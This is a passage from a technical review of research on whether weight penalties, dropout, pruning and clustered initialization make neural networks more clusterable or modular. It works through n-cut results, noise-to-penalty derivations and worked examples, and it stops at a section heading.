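Filan and colleagues write that L1 and L2 penalties promote absolute clusterability in MLPs before pruning but not after. This is correct for L1, but for L2 it conflicts with their own tables, where the pruned MLPs have lower n-cuts with the penalty than without it, by 0.55 on MNIST and 0.16 on Fashion-MNIST. The tables are probably more reliable than the statement, although a difference of 0.16 between averages of five runs could be due to chance.

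Among the MLPs, L2 gave its best results on the polynomial task, at least before pruning, when it increased the gap from 0.38 to 1.75. After pruning, all five networks trained with L2 still had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, but so did all five trained without it, and L2 raised the n-cut itself from 8.01 to 8.44. The reported test loss was also about three times as high with L2, both before and after pruning. Some of the increase may be the penalty itself, which software often includes in the reported loss.

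### Disconnected groups

L2 training occasionally produced MLPs with an n-cut near zero. Filan and colleagues attribute this to very unbalanced clusterings, in which small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest of the network.

The n-cut penalizes a cluster of one neuron, but not a cluster of two neurons that are barely connected to anything else. Suppose a connection of strength 0.001 joins two neurons, and their connections to the rest of the network total 0.00001. The pair has a volume of 0.00201, so its crossing share is only 0.005, even though its neurons hardly affect anything. The network needs 11 such groups for the n-cut of 12 clusters to approach zero. The twelfth cluster can be the rest of the network, since almost none of its weight leads out of it.

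Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt that the near-zero values did not reflect the clusterability of the bulk of the network. This is reasonable, but they therefore selected the L2 networks by their outcome, and they do not report how many runs they discarded. Removing the tiny groups from every network and then clustering what remained would have been better, because a network with only two or three such groups would pass their check and still have a misleadingly low n-cut.

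This could explain the strange results for small CNNs. Before pruning, L2 gave them the largest gap in the table between their n-cut and that of their shuffles, at 8.05 against 10.25 on MNIST. After pruning, their n-cut rose to 10.75, and every network was less clusterable than its typical shuffle. Without L2, pruning lowered the n-cut of the same design.

If three of the 12 clusters were small, nearly isolated groups of neurons joined by tiny weights, and the rest of the network had uniform connections that the algorithm split evenly among the other nine, the n-cut would be about 8. Shuffling would scatter the tiny weights and break up the small groups, so the shuffled networks would have a much higher n-cut, as they did. Magnitude pruning would delete the tiny weights, and the small groups would drop out of the graph, which excludes neurons with no connections. Only the rest of the network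 would remain, and its n-cut would be high.

This is a guess that the published averages can't confirm. Measuring the sizes of the clusters in the unpruned CNNs would settle it. If most of the clusters contain a substantial share of the channels and of the connection weight, L2 did divide these networks into groups, and pruning destroyed the division. Until someone checks, the small CNNs are weak evidence that L2 promotes useful clusters.

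In the VGGs, L2 raised the n-cut slightly and lowered the shuffles' n-cut to about 2, which suggests it made the weights still more uneven. Adding dropout removed this effect. Before pruning, VGGs trained with both L2 and dropout had an n-cut of 8.36 and their shuffles averaged 8.25, close to the values for dropout alone.

### The L1 penalty

Filan and colleagues also trained each design with an L1 penalty of the same strength, 5 × 10⁻⁵.

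| Network and task | N-cut before pruning | Shuffles before | N-cut after pruning | Shuffles after | Runs with p < 0.02, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 and 0 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 8.41 | 7.21 | 9.94 | 4.59 | 0 and 0 of 5 |
| MLP, 512 polynomials | 9.21 | 9.28 | 6.67 | 8.47 | 3 and 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 10.31 | 5.30 | 9.31 | 3.05 | 0 and 0 of 5 |
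| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 9.98 | 7.49 | 10.28 | 8.62 | 0 and 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 4.70 | 0.74 | 0 and 0 of 5 |

On the image tasks, no network was more clusterable than all its shuffles in any of the 50 measurements. Before pruning, L1 always lowered the n-cut compared with no regularization, sometimes by a lot. In the MLPs and small CNNs, it lowered the n-cut of the shuffles much more than that of the trained networks. In the VGGs, it lowered the n-cut of the trained networks by 2.90 and that of the shuffles by only 1.75, but the trained networks were still far less clusterable than their shuffles. Pruned VGGs trained with L1 had an n-cut of 4.70, compared with 6.34 for dropout. L1 was therefore the best method for VGGs by absolute clusterability, but randomly rearranging the same weights gives an n-cut of 0.74.

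The shuffled networks have such low n-cuts because L1 leaves few strong weights, and shuffling scatters them. In a working classifier, strong weights often have to connect to the same neuron, since a neuron that combines evidence from many pixels needs many strong inputs. This makes it hard for an L1-trained network to have a lower n-cut than its shuffles.

Pruning the MNIST MLPs raised their n-cut from 9.06 to 10.06, close to the range for untrained networks. Their test accuracy stayed at 98%. As in the small CNNs with L2, pruning may have removed weakly connected groups that had made the n-cut look low.

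The polynomial task is again the exception. After pruning, the L1-trained networks had an n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.47 for their shuffles, the largest gap for any method on that task. All 512 polynomials are built from just eight distinct terms, so a network with few strong weights may do best by calculating the terms separately. However, the L1 networks had a much higher reported test loss than unregularized ones (0.19 compared with 0.02 after pruning).

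### Weights that specialize in one task

L1 looks much better when judged by what the weights do than when judged by n-cut. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained 30 MLPs per condition, each with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, to do five calculations on the same pair of seven-bit numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each calculation had its own seven output neurons, but all five shared the hidden layers.

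They measured how much each weight contributes to each calculation by setting that weight to zero, leaving everything else unchanged, and averaging the squared change in the outputs. For each calculation, they then selected the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, leaving out any with practically no effect.

A retention test checks whether the selected weights can do the calculation by themselves. It sets all the other weights to zero, keeps the biases, and divides the resulting accuracy by that of the full network. In the L1-trained networks, the weights selected for one calculation kept most of the full network's accuracy on that calculation and did worse on the others. Feeding the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights produced a(a + b) without further training.

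The separation was far from complete, though. Accuracy is the share of correct output bits, and random guessing gets half of the bits right, so a network that has completely lost an ability still scores 0.5 or more. Shi and colleagues also trained networks in which one calculation counted five times as much in the loss. Even in the conditions with the clearest separation, relative accuracy on the target calculation was only about 0.16 to 0.19 higher than the average on the other four.

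Their modularity score M measures how far each weight's influence is concentrated on one calculation. If pᵣ is the share of a weight's influence that goes to calculation r, adjusted for the size of the outputs, the weight's concentration is

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

The value of z is 0 for a weight that affects all five calculations equally, 0.375 for a weight that affects two equally, and 1 for a weight that affects only one. M is the average of z over the selected weights in a layer, with more influential weights counting for more.

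Without an L1 penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. At a penalty strength of 1, it was 0.44 in the second layer and 0.48 in the third. In the third layer, it reached 0.88 at a strength of 5 and was 0.87 at 10. The second layer leveled off at intermediate values, and the first stayed much less specialized. To track M during training, the experimenters used each weight's gradient to estimate the effect of silencing it. Actually silencing the weights at the end of training gave a similar pattern.

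These strengths can't be compared directly with 5 × 10⁻⁵, because Shi and colleagues penalize the average absolute weight in each layer instead of the sum, and they report strengths five times those used in training. At a reported strength of 5, the penalty on each weight between hidden layers is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times its absolute value. The penalty per weight is 21 times as strong in the much smaller first layer, so a weaker penalty can't explain why that layer stayed less specialized. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers calculate features that several tasks share.

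They also replaced L1 with L2 at a reported strength of 5. Compared with L1, L2 left larger sets of selected weights, which were worse at their own calculation, and M was lower in the deeper layers. This fits their explanation that an L1 penalty can hold an unneeded weight at exactly zero, while an L2 penalty pulls less as the weight shrinks. But the two penalties are not equally strong at the same setting. For a weight of 0.05, this L2 penalty pulls only a tenth as hard as the L1 penalty. A fairer comparison would adjust the settings until both kinds of network were equally accurate, or had weights of the same total size.

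M and the n-cut can give different results because M doesn't depend on where a weight's input comes from. Suppose 20 shared neurons all connect to five specialist neurons, each of which feeds one output, and every connection has strength 1. Each of these connections affects only one output, so M is 1. If we divide the neurons into five clusters, each with one specialist, its output and four of the shared neurons, the crossing share is 0.76, only slightly below the 0.80 of a network with uniform connections. The L1-trained networks resemble this example, with shared early layers and specialized late ones, so they could have both a high M and a high n-cut.

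Rescaling changes the n-cut but not M, because silencing a weight has the same effect on the outputs whether or not the network has been rescaled. But M requires someone to specify the tasks in advance, so it can't detect a division that nobody thought to look for. Measuring both on the same networks would show how often they disagree.

### Low-rank weight matrices

Several studies have found that weight decay favors low-rank weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns. Within each pattern, every neuron's incoming weights are a multiple of the same list of numbers. The rank is the number of patterns needed, and the singular values are their strengths.

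Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, explain how this can happen under SGD. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example has rank at most one, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Weight decay gradually erases old updates, so the weights are approximately a sum of recent ones. If decay is fast enough, this sum has low rank. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average rank fell with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove the stronger result that with enough training by SGD and weight decay, each weight matrix of a ReLU network has approximately rank two.

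If the clusterability experiments had used SGD, this mechanism would have been negligible at their settings. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 5 × 10⁻⁵, old updates would take millions of steps to fade, and the MNIST MLPs trained for about 9,400 steps before pruning. The upper limit on rank that Galanti and colleagues derive would be several billion, while the rank of these matrices can't exceed 256 in any case. Adam shrinks some weights much faster, as explained above, but their proof doesn't cover Adam.

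Weight decay works differently when a network multiplies two weight matrices directly, as transformers do in their attention layers. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that an L2 penalty on the two matrices acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. This removes weak patterns from the product, just as an L1 penalty removes small weights. In a simple linear case with a penalty of 0.3, patterns of strength 1 and 0.2 become 0.7 and 0. With a single matrix, both patterns would survive, at strengths of about 0.77 and 0.15. Kobayashi and colleagues also observed lower ranks with decoupled weight decay, and found signs of the effect in the published weights of the language model LLaMA 2.

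The single-matrix case agrees with *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026), which points out that ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion and so does not by itself favor removing the small ones. Rank falls when the loss keeps rebuilding only some of the patterns that weight decay shrinks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that rank falls further as weight decay gets stronger, until the weights collapse.

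Low rank does not imply clusters, however, because rank counts the independent patterns of weights in a layer, while the n-cut depends on which neurons those patterns connect. For example, if two layers of 12 neurons each are joined by 144 connections of equal strength, the matrix has rank one, the lowest possible, and the n-cut for 12 clusters is 11. If each neuron instead connects to only one neuron in the other layer, the matrix has rank 12, the highest possible, and the n-cut is 0.

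Very low rank makes clusters impossible. For two layers to split into 12 groups with connections only within each group, the weight matrix between them needs a rank of at least 12. With a rank of one, all neurons in a layer divide their connection weight among the neurons in the other layer in the same proportions. The lower bound from spectral clustering then shows that no division into k clusters can have an n-cut below k − 1, however uneven the weights are.

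Low rank might therefore help explain why unpruned MLPs trained on images with an L2 penalty were less clusterable than their shuffles. In a low-rank matrix with uneven weights, the strong weights tend to lie in the same rows and columns, which creates hubs. Shuffling scatters those weights. Someone could test this explanation by measuring the rank of the weight matrices in networks trained with and without L2, and checking whether the networks with the lowest ranks also have the most negative gaps.

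## Why would dropout favour clusters where weight decay does not?

Dropout made MLPs more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, while an L2 penalty mostly made their weights more uneven. Qian and colleagues propose that dropout acts as noise that grows with a neuron's activity, and that such noise penalizes mixing unrelated signals in one neuron. In their account, an L2 penalty corresponds to noise of constant size, which does not penalize mixing. The link between noise and penalties follows from a short derivation, but the claim about mixing rests on simulations.

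### From noise to a penalty

In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output layer, trained on squared error, hidden neuron j has activation hⱼ, and its connection to output i has weight Wᵢⱼ. At each training step, we add random noise ηⱼ to each activation. The ηⱼ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²|hⱼ|^α. With α = 0, the noise has the same typical size whatever the activation. With α = 1, it resembles the Poisson-like variability of biological neurons, and with α = 2, its typical size is proportional to the magnitude of the activation.

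The noise shifts output i by Σⱼ Wᵢⱼηⱼ. This shift averages zero, so it doesn't interact with the error the network already makes. Squaring it gives products of the form WᵢⱼWᵢₖηⱼηₖ, which also average zero unless j and k are the same neuron. What remains is

expected extra error = σ² Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

With α = 0, the activations disappear and the extra error is σ² Σ Wᵢⱼ², an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights.

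For dropout, the usual software divides the surviving activations by 1 − p during training, so that the average stays the same. The noise is then −h with probability p and hp/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. Its average is zero and its variance is

ph² + (1 − p) × h²p²/(1 − p)² = h² × p/(1 − p)

Dropout has α = 2 and σ² = p/(1 − p), so the variance of its noise is ph²/(1 − p). Qian and colleagues leave out the rescaling and give the variance as ph², which makes little difference at their dropout rate of 0.05. At the rate of 0.5 used for the MNIST MLPs, the variance with rescaling is h², so the noise is typically as large as the activation.

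In *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (2020), Arora, Bartlett and colleagues derived this penalty for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, before anyone had connected it with modularity. In *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), Zhang and Xu tested whether the penalty can replace dropout by training networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one or the other. Both methods gave test accuracies above 88%, compared with 79% for networks trained with neither. At the small learning rate they used, the penalty seems to account for most of dropout's effect.

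In a deeper network, noise from one layer passes through all the later ones, so the exact extra error is complicated. Qian and colleagues ignore this effect and add up the penalties of the individual layers, calling the sum a weighted-activity penalty.

### The rotation example

Suppose a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has to reproduce its inputs. The simplest solution sets both weight matrices to the identity, W₁ = W₂ = I, which gives two separate pathways. Another solution produces the same outputs by rotating the inputs by 45 degrees in the first layer and rotating them back in the second. Every weight is then 0.71 or −0.71, and each hidden neuron mixes both inputs.

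| | Separate pathways | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| N-cut for two clusters | 0 | 1 |
| L2 penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Dropout-type penalty (α = 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed L1–L2 penalty | 2 | 2.83 |

The L2 penalty is the sum of four squared weights of 1 in the first network and eight squared weights of 0.5 in the second, so it is the same for both.

For the dropout-type penalty, assume that the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The mean square of a hidden neuron's activation then equals the sum of its squared incoming weights. Leaving out the factor σ², the penalty is

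Σⱼ (sum of squared outgoing weights of j) × (sum of squared incoming weights of j)

Both sums are 1 for every hidden neuron in both networks, so the penalty is 2 either way.

The mixed penalty comes from Poisson-like noise (α = 1) in the special case where only one input is nonzero in each training example, known as one-hot inputs. A hidden neuron's activation then has the size of a single incoming weight, and adding up the examples gives

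L₁₂ = Σⱼ (sum of squared outgoing weights of j) × (sum of absolute incoming weights of j)

The absolute values of a hidden neuron's incoming weights add up to 1 in the separate network and 1.41 in the rotated one, so rotation raises the penalty from 2 to 2.83. One-hot inputs would not help dropout in the same way, because α = 2 squares the activations, so the incoming weights again count as squares.

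Dropout-type noise therefore does not favor separate pathways over mixed ones in this linear network. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proved that in a linear network with one hidden layer, dropout pushes toward solutions in which the size of the incoming weights times the size of the outgoing weights is the same for every hidden neuron. This spreads influence evenly across neurons instead of concentrating it in a few, which is consistent with the sign that dropout discourages hubs in the VGGs. But both networks in the example already meet this condition. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deep linear networks and leaves nonlinear activations as an open question.

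### How a ReLU could make mixing costly

If dropout favors separate pathways, the reason must involve the nonlinearity, but a ReLU alone is not enough. Suppose every input x is as likely as −x. A ReLU neuron with no bias outputs zero for one of the two, so its mean square is half that of a linear neuron. The dropout penalty is still a product of squared weights, and rotating the weights does not increase it.

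Biases can make dropout favour giving each signal its own neuron when weight decay does not. Suppose two signals s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons have to pass them on. If each neuron carries one signal, each neuron's mean square activation is 1/3, and the dropout penalty (again without σ²) is 0.67. If the neurons instead carry the rotated signals (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, the second is often negative, and the ReLU would set those negative values to zero. Adding a bias of 0.71 keeps the second signal positive but also makes its neuron more active. Each neuron's mean square activation is then 7/12, and the dropout penalty rises to 1.17. The L2 penalty on the weights is 4 in both cases.

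A third neuron could carry the negative part of the difference, which would remove the mixed network's need for a bias and bring its penalty back to 0.67. However, the unmixed network could use a third neuron to duplicate one of the others, which would lower its penalty to 0.5. The example shows that ReLUs and biases can make dropout favor separation where L2 doesn't, but it doesn't prove that they have this effect in trained networks.

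### Simulations with four independent functions

Qian and colleagues trained MLPs with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input, so a network with four separate pathways could solve the task perfectly. The neurons were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative totals by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

To find pathways, they scored two neurons in the same layer as similar if their absolute incoming weights had similar proportions, then calculated the normalized Laplacian of the resulting graph. Four separate groups produce four eigenvalues near 0 and a large gap before the fifth. This is close to the first steps of the n-cut procedure, but the graph links neurons that share sources instead of neurons that connect to each other. They also did not compare the result with shuffled weights.

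| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant noise (α = 0) | No clear groups |
| Poisson-like noise (α = 1) | Four groups |
| Noise proportional to activity (α = 2) | Four groups |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.05 | Modular connections |
| Weighted-activity penalty, no noise | Four groups |
| L2 penalty | No clear groups |
| Linear network, α = 2 | Dense connections, no groups |

The results match the explanation, but the direct evidence on dropout is limited to example weight matrices and eigenvalues in an appendix, all at one unusually low dropout rate. Besides being linear, the control network has no biases and is trained to reproduce its inputs instead of computing nonlinear functions, so comparing it with the main experiment can't show which of these three differences matters.

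The mixed L1–L2 penalty was tested on a separate set of linear networks with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Both Poisson-like noise with one-hot inputs and the mixed penalty without noise divided the hidden neurons among the four inputs. An L2 penalty left dense connections. An L1 penalty left sparse connections that did not form modules, so sparsity alone did not produce the division.

Under the weighted-activity penalty, networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons became less modular than those with leaky ReLUs. Qian and colleagues had predicted this because tanh and sigmoid level off for large inputs, which weakens the penalty's effect on the incoming weights. They found the sigmoid networks slightly more modular than the tanh ones and attribute this to tanh being almost linear near zero. The bias example suggests another reason, which is that a tanh neuron can carry a negative difference without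 a bias, whereas a sigmoid neuron's output is always positive.

Stronger noise made small networks more modular but less accurate, even with the noise turned off for testing. The main simulations used a noise variance of 0.01h², near the point where the two effects balanced. Dropout has about five times that variance at a rate of 0.05 and a hundred times that variance at 0.5. The MNIST MLPs had wider layers, which average out more of the noise, so this is only a rough comparison. It fits the results on the datasets where dropout greatly lowered both n-cut and accuracy.

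Finding the separate pathways also takes a lot of data, and the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. Qian and colleagues explain that to learn that an output ignores an input, the network has to estimate how the output changes in every direction around a point, which requires several examples close together. If the functions are roughly linear over a fifth of each input's range, the number of examples needed for D inputs grows in proportion to D × 5ᴰ. Going from four inputs to eight would multiply the number of examples by 1,250.

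### Does the explanation fit image classifiers?

The simulations don't directly explain why dropout lowered the n-cut of MNIST MLPs, because MNIST doesn't contain four independent functions for a network to learn. The ten outputs of a digit classifier all depend on overlapping sets of pixels, and the network has to combine evidence from across the image.

Qian and colleagues studied tasks that require some mixing by rotating two of the four signals by 45 degrees, either before or after the nonlinear functions. With the weighted-activity penalty, the networks mixed these two signals in only one layer, the first or the last, and kept all four separate elsewhere. An image classifier might similarly combine signals only where the task requires it. But this task still had a clean underlying division, and nobody has shown that digit recognition has one.

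A simpler explanation, which does not assume independent parts, is that dropout weakens connections that carry little relevant information because they still add to the expected error. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* reports a similar effect. Dropout removed information about one input from the network when the task was to ignore it and copy the other, but not when the task was XOR, which needs both inputs. However, an L2 penalty also shrinks useless connections, so this can explain the difference between the methods only if penalising activity makes dropout shrink them more selectively.

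The derivation also assumes squared error, whereas classifiers usually train on a loss based on predicted probabilities. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the approximate penalty for logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer, when dropout applies to its inputs:

½ × p/(1 − p) × Σ q(1 − q) Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ²

The first sum runs over the training examples, q is the predicted probability of one of the two classes, and βⱼ is the weight on input xⱼ. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so the penalty on the same weights is about 25 times smaller for the confident prediction. The approximation understates the penalty for very confident predictions, but the penalty is still smaller for them than for uncertain ones. In a classifier, dropout should therefore act mainly through the images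 that the network still classifies with low confidence. The squared-error derivation does not include this effect.

Lange and colleagues used the same rotation argument to predict that an L2 penalty would barely affect their modularity score on MNIST, but the penalty raised it. That score doesn't measure connections, so the result doesn't directly contradict the simulations, but it does show that the penalty's symmetry alone doesn't determine the result of training. Rotating a layer of ReLU neurons generally changes what the network computes, so the two solutions in the linear example have no exact counterparts in an ordinary MLP. Adam also scales each weight's update separately, which breaks the symmetry even when the penalty has it. This may be why L2 changed the clusterability of image classifiers at all.

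The theory also doesn't explain why dropout had almost no effect on small CNNs before pruning, or why VGGs needed both dropout and pruning to become more clusterable than versions of themselves with shuffled weights. There is no comparable test for transformers, although *Explicit Dropout* (2026) proposes a deterministic version of the dropout penalty for them, which would make such a test easier.

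Naming two digits side by side would be a good test, because the task has real images and two independent parts. MLPs could train on it with dropout, constant noise or an L2 penalty, but without pruning. If the explanation is right, dropout should separate the two digits more than the other methods do, and this advantage should shrink when the task is to name a single digit.

### Selective neurons and near-copies

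Dropout's penalty may also produce clusters without separating unrelated signals. Wager and colleagues emphasize that dropout favors rare but useful features, because it doesn't penalize a weight on examples where the weight's input is zero. They simulated a task with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples containing useful features, logistic regression scored 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. In a hidden layer, the same effect might encourage strong connections from neurons that respond to only a few kinds of image, and these connections could form clusters even in a task without independent parts.

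However, a hidden layer's features are learned, and the dropout penalty is often lower when neurons share the work of producing an output than when they specialize. Suppose two neurons together must contribute 2 to an output on each of two examples. If both contribute 1 each time, their squared contributions add up to 4. If each handles one example alone, the squares add up to 8. Zhang and Xu use this kind of argument to explain why dropout makes the incoming weights of different neurons point in the same few directions, which they call condensation.

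This supports Lange and colleagues' preferred explanation, that dropout makes neurons into near-copies, and also shows why L2 differs. If we replace a neuron with two copies and halve their outgoing weights, the dropout penalty falls by half. Even after we rescale the copies to balance their incoming and outgoing weights, the total L2 penalty only matches its original value, so L2 does not favour redundancy as dropout does.

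Zhang and Xu found condensation in small tanh and ReLU networks and, to some extent, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Condensation isn't a general consequence of noisy training, since training a small network with batches of two examples added plenty of noise without producing it. Adding the dropout penalty to an already trained network produced condensation without any random dropping.

Other evidence on redundancy is mixed:

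- *RED* (2021) reports that dropout in the last layer of a ResNet-56 increased the share of parameters that the software could remove by merging redundant neurons, though the results varied widely between runs.
- *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small MLPs by up to half, most sharply in narrow ones. Its proposed explanation is that redundant copies take up space that other features could have used.
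- *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found almost no effect of dropout on a different kind of redundancy, in which a random subset of a layer's neurons does nearly as well as the whole layer.

Dropout could produce both near-copies and separate pathways, if neurons that serve the same output become near-copies while those that serve different outputs separate. But copying alone doesn't lower the n-cut, so it matters which effect occurs in image classifiers. Tanh networks could help distinguish the two, because condensation occurs in them but the weighted-activity penalty separated their pathways much less than those of leaky ReLU networks. If dropout lowered the n-cut of tanh MLPs on MNIST, relative to their shuffles, as much as it does with ReLUs, redundancy would be the more likely cause. If the effect mostly disappeared, that would favor the explanation based on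 mixing.

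## How large and how stable are the effects?

The table converts the main n-cut results of Filan and colleagues to crossing shares, which are easier to judge. The average for the shuffled networks is in parentheses. For comparison, a network with uniform connections and evenly split layers has a crossing share of 92%.

| Network and dataset | Untrained | Trained | Trained with dropout | Pruned | Pruned with dropout |
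|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 86% | 84% (85%) | 83% (86%) | 74% (77%) | 70% (77%) |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 82% (84%) | 81% (84%) | 72% (75%) | 68% (76%) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 91% | 89% (89%) | 89% (89%) | 87% (84%) | 86% (84%) |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 89% (89%) | 88% (89%) | 86% (84%) | 83% (83%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 71% | 68% (32%) | 74% (69%) | 68% (30%) | 53% (66%) |

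In the MLPs, most of a typical cluster's connection weight links it to other clusters in every condition. On MNIST, training, pruning and dropout together lower this share from 86% to 70%. The share is 77% in the shuffled networks, so sparsity and uneven weights account for a little over half of the drop. The arrangement of the weights accounts for the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

The VGGs trained with dropout and pruning have the lowest crossing share in the table and the largest gap below their shuffled versions, about 14 points. Even so, slightly more than half of a typical cluster's connection weight leaves the cluster.

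These averages don't show how much the clusters within a network differ. A crossing share of 53% could come from 12 similar clusters, or from four almost isolated clusters and eight with 80% of their weight leaving. The second network would be much more useful to someone who wants to isolate a single group of neurons. Publishing the crossing share of each cluster would distinguish the two.

### Statistical significance and size

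A difference between a network and its shuffles can be very reliable but tiny. ResNet-50, one of the public ImageNet classifiers, has an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles average 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. That puts the network about 60 standard deviations below the average, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the network's crossing share is only half a percentage point lower, at 34.4% compared with 34.9% for the shuffles.

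The pruned VGGs with dropout are only about eight standard deviations below their shuffles, but their advantage in crossing share is 27 times as large. In a network with millions of connections, random differences between shuffles can almost average out, so significance tests may detect effects too small to matter in practice.

### Networks that start with clusters

Clustered initialization, which strengthens connections within randomly chosen groups before training, gives a rough idea of how low the crossing share can go. In MLPs trained on MNIST, it produced a crossing share of 73% before pruning and 48% after. On Fashion-MNIST, the shares were 73% and 52%. Test accuracy after pruning was within about 0.1 percentage points of that of ordinary pruned networks on both datasets.

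An MLP can classify digits equally well with much weaker connections between its clusters than ordinary training produces. On MNIST, clustered initialization lowered the crossing share of pruned networks by 26 points, while dropout lowered it by 4.4 points. However, the initial groups were random and unrelated to the task, so a low crossing share doesn't show that each cluster does something a person would recognize.

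Clustered initialization worked much less well in CNNs. In small CNNs trained on MNIST, the crossing share before pruning was 88% with clustered initialization and 89% without it. After pruning, it was 85% with clustered initialization and 87% without it. No VGG with clustered initialization had a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffles.

The CNNs also started with weaker clusters than the MLPs. Filan and colleagues multiplied the weights between groups by 0.8 in CNNs and by 0.6 in MLPs, and strengthened the weights within groups to keep the average the same. With ten groups, the weights within a group started 3.5 times as strong as those between groups in the CNNs, and almost eight times as strong in the MLPs.

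This doesn't fully explain the poor results. At those settings, about 72% of the connection weight in a small CNN would run between groups before training. After training, 88% ran between the best 12 clusters the algorithm found. Using 12 clusters instead of ten raises the figure slightly, but training seems to have undone most of the initial division. Measuring the original groups at several points during training would show when this happened.

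Filan and colleagues also tried rewarding clusterability directly, by adding the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which are low when a graph is easy to divide, to the loss. They tested this on small MLPs with MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. After pruning, the crossing share was 46% with the extra term and 59% without it, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

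Before pruning, the extra term lowered the crossing share from 84% to 74%, but shuffled versions of those networks averaged 68%. The paper describes the method as improving both absolute and relative clusterability, though its results support the claim about relative clusterability only after pruning.

### Changing the number of clusters

The crossing share depends heavily on how many clusters the algorithm has to find. The table shows the share for pruned MNIST MLPs, again with the averages for their shuffles in parentheses.

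| Clusters | Uniform network | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16.7% (16.5%) | 16.6% (16.2%) |
| 4 | 75% | 50.0% (51.1%) | 46.0% (51.0%) |
| 7 | 86% | 65.1% (67.3%) | 60.3% (67.3%) |
| 10 | 90% | 71.4% (74.0%) | 66.9% (74.2%) |
| 12 | 92% | 74.0% (76.5%) | 69.6% (77.1%) |

In these networks, most connection weight leaves its cluster when there are seven or more clusters, but not when there are two. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* called its MLPs rather monolithic when using four clusters, with around 50% of connection weight crossing between clusters.

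The advantage over the shuffles is more stable. With dropout, it rises from 5 points with four clusters to 7.5 with 12, but barely changes between seven and 12. Without dropout, it levels off at about 2.5 points. With two clusters, neither group of networks has any advantage, probably because the algorithm separates early layers from late ones.

On CIFAR-10, changing the number of clusters reverses the conclusion. With two clusters, nine of the ten pruned MLPs trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. With four, seven or ten clusters, only one or two did. The two-cluster difference was statistically clear but small. The average crossing share was 15.3% for the networks and 15.7% for their shuffles.

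Filan and colleagues conclude that their results probably hold unless the number of clusters is very small or close to the number of neurons. That seems right for MLPs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They tested other numbers of clusters only on pruned MLPs, so nobody knows whether the larger effect in VGGs depends on using 12 clusters.

### Random seeds, architectures and tasks

Most conditions have only five training runs, each starting from different random weights. This is enough to establish the effect of dropout in pruned MNIST MLPs, where dropout lowers the average crossing share by 4.4 percentage points and the standard deviation between runs is about 0.4 points.

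Harder tasks can produce more variation. With four clusters, one of the ten pruned CIFAR-10 MLPs trained without dropout had a crossing share of 57%, while the average was about 52% and several others were close to 50%. A sample of only five runs could easily miss such an outlier, or include it and skew the average.

After pruning, dropout lowers the crossing share in all five rows of the first table, by 2 to 3 points in the small CNNs, 4 to 5 in the MLPs and 15 in the VGGs. Before pruning, the direction of its effect varies across architectures, from a drop of 1.5 points in the Fashion-MNIST MLPs to a rise of 5.5 points in the VGGs.

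Pruning without dropout lowers the crossing share by about 10 points in the MLPs, 2 in the small CNNs and half a point in the VGGs. The effect of the L2 penalty is even less predictable, because it can raise or lower the crossing share depending on the network, the task and whether pruning follows.

The task can affect clusterability more than dropout does. Pruned MLPs that counted vertical lines had a crossing share of 61%, and those that recognized digits had 74%, even though the images had the same format. That difference is about three times the effect of dropout on MNIST. An engineer therefore can't infer much from a network's crossing share without knowing what is normal for its architecture and task.

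An effect that is large on one measure of clusterability may be small or absent on another, because different measures based on neurons' behavior group neurons differently.

### Do the same clusters recur?

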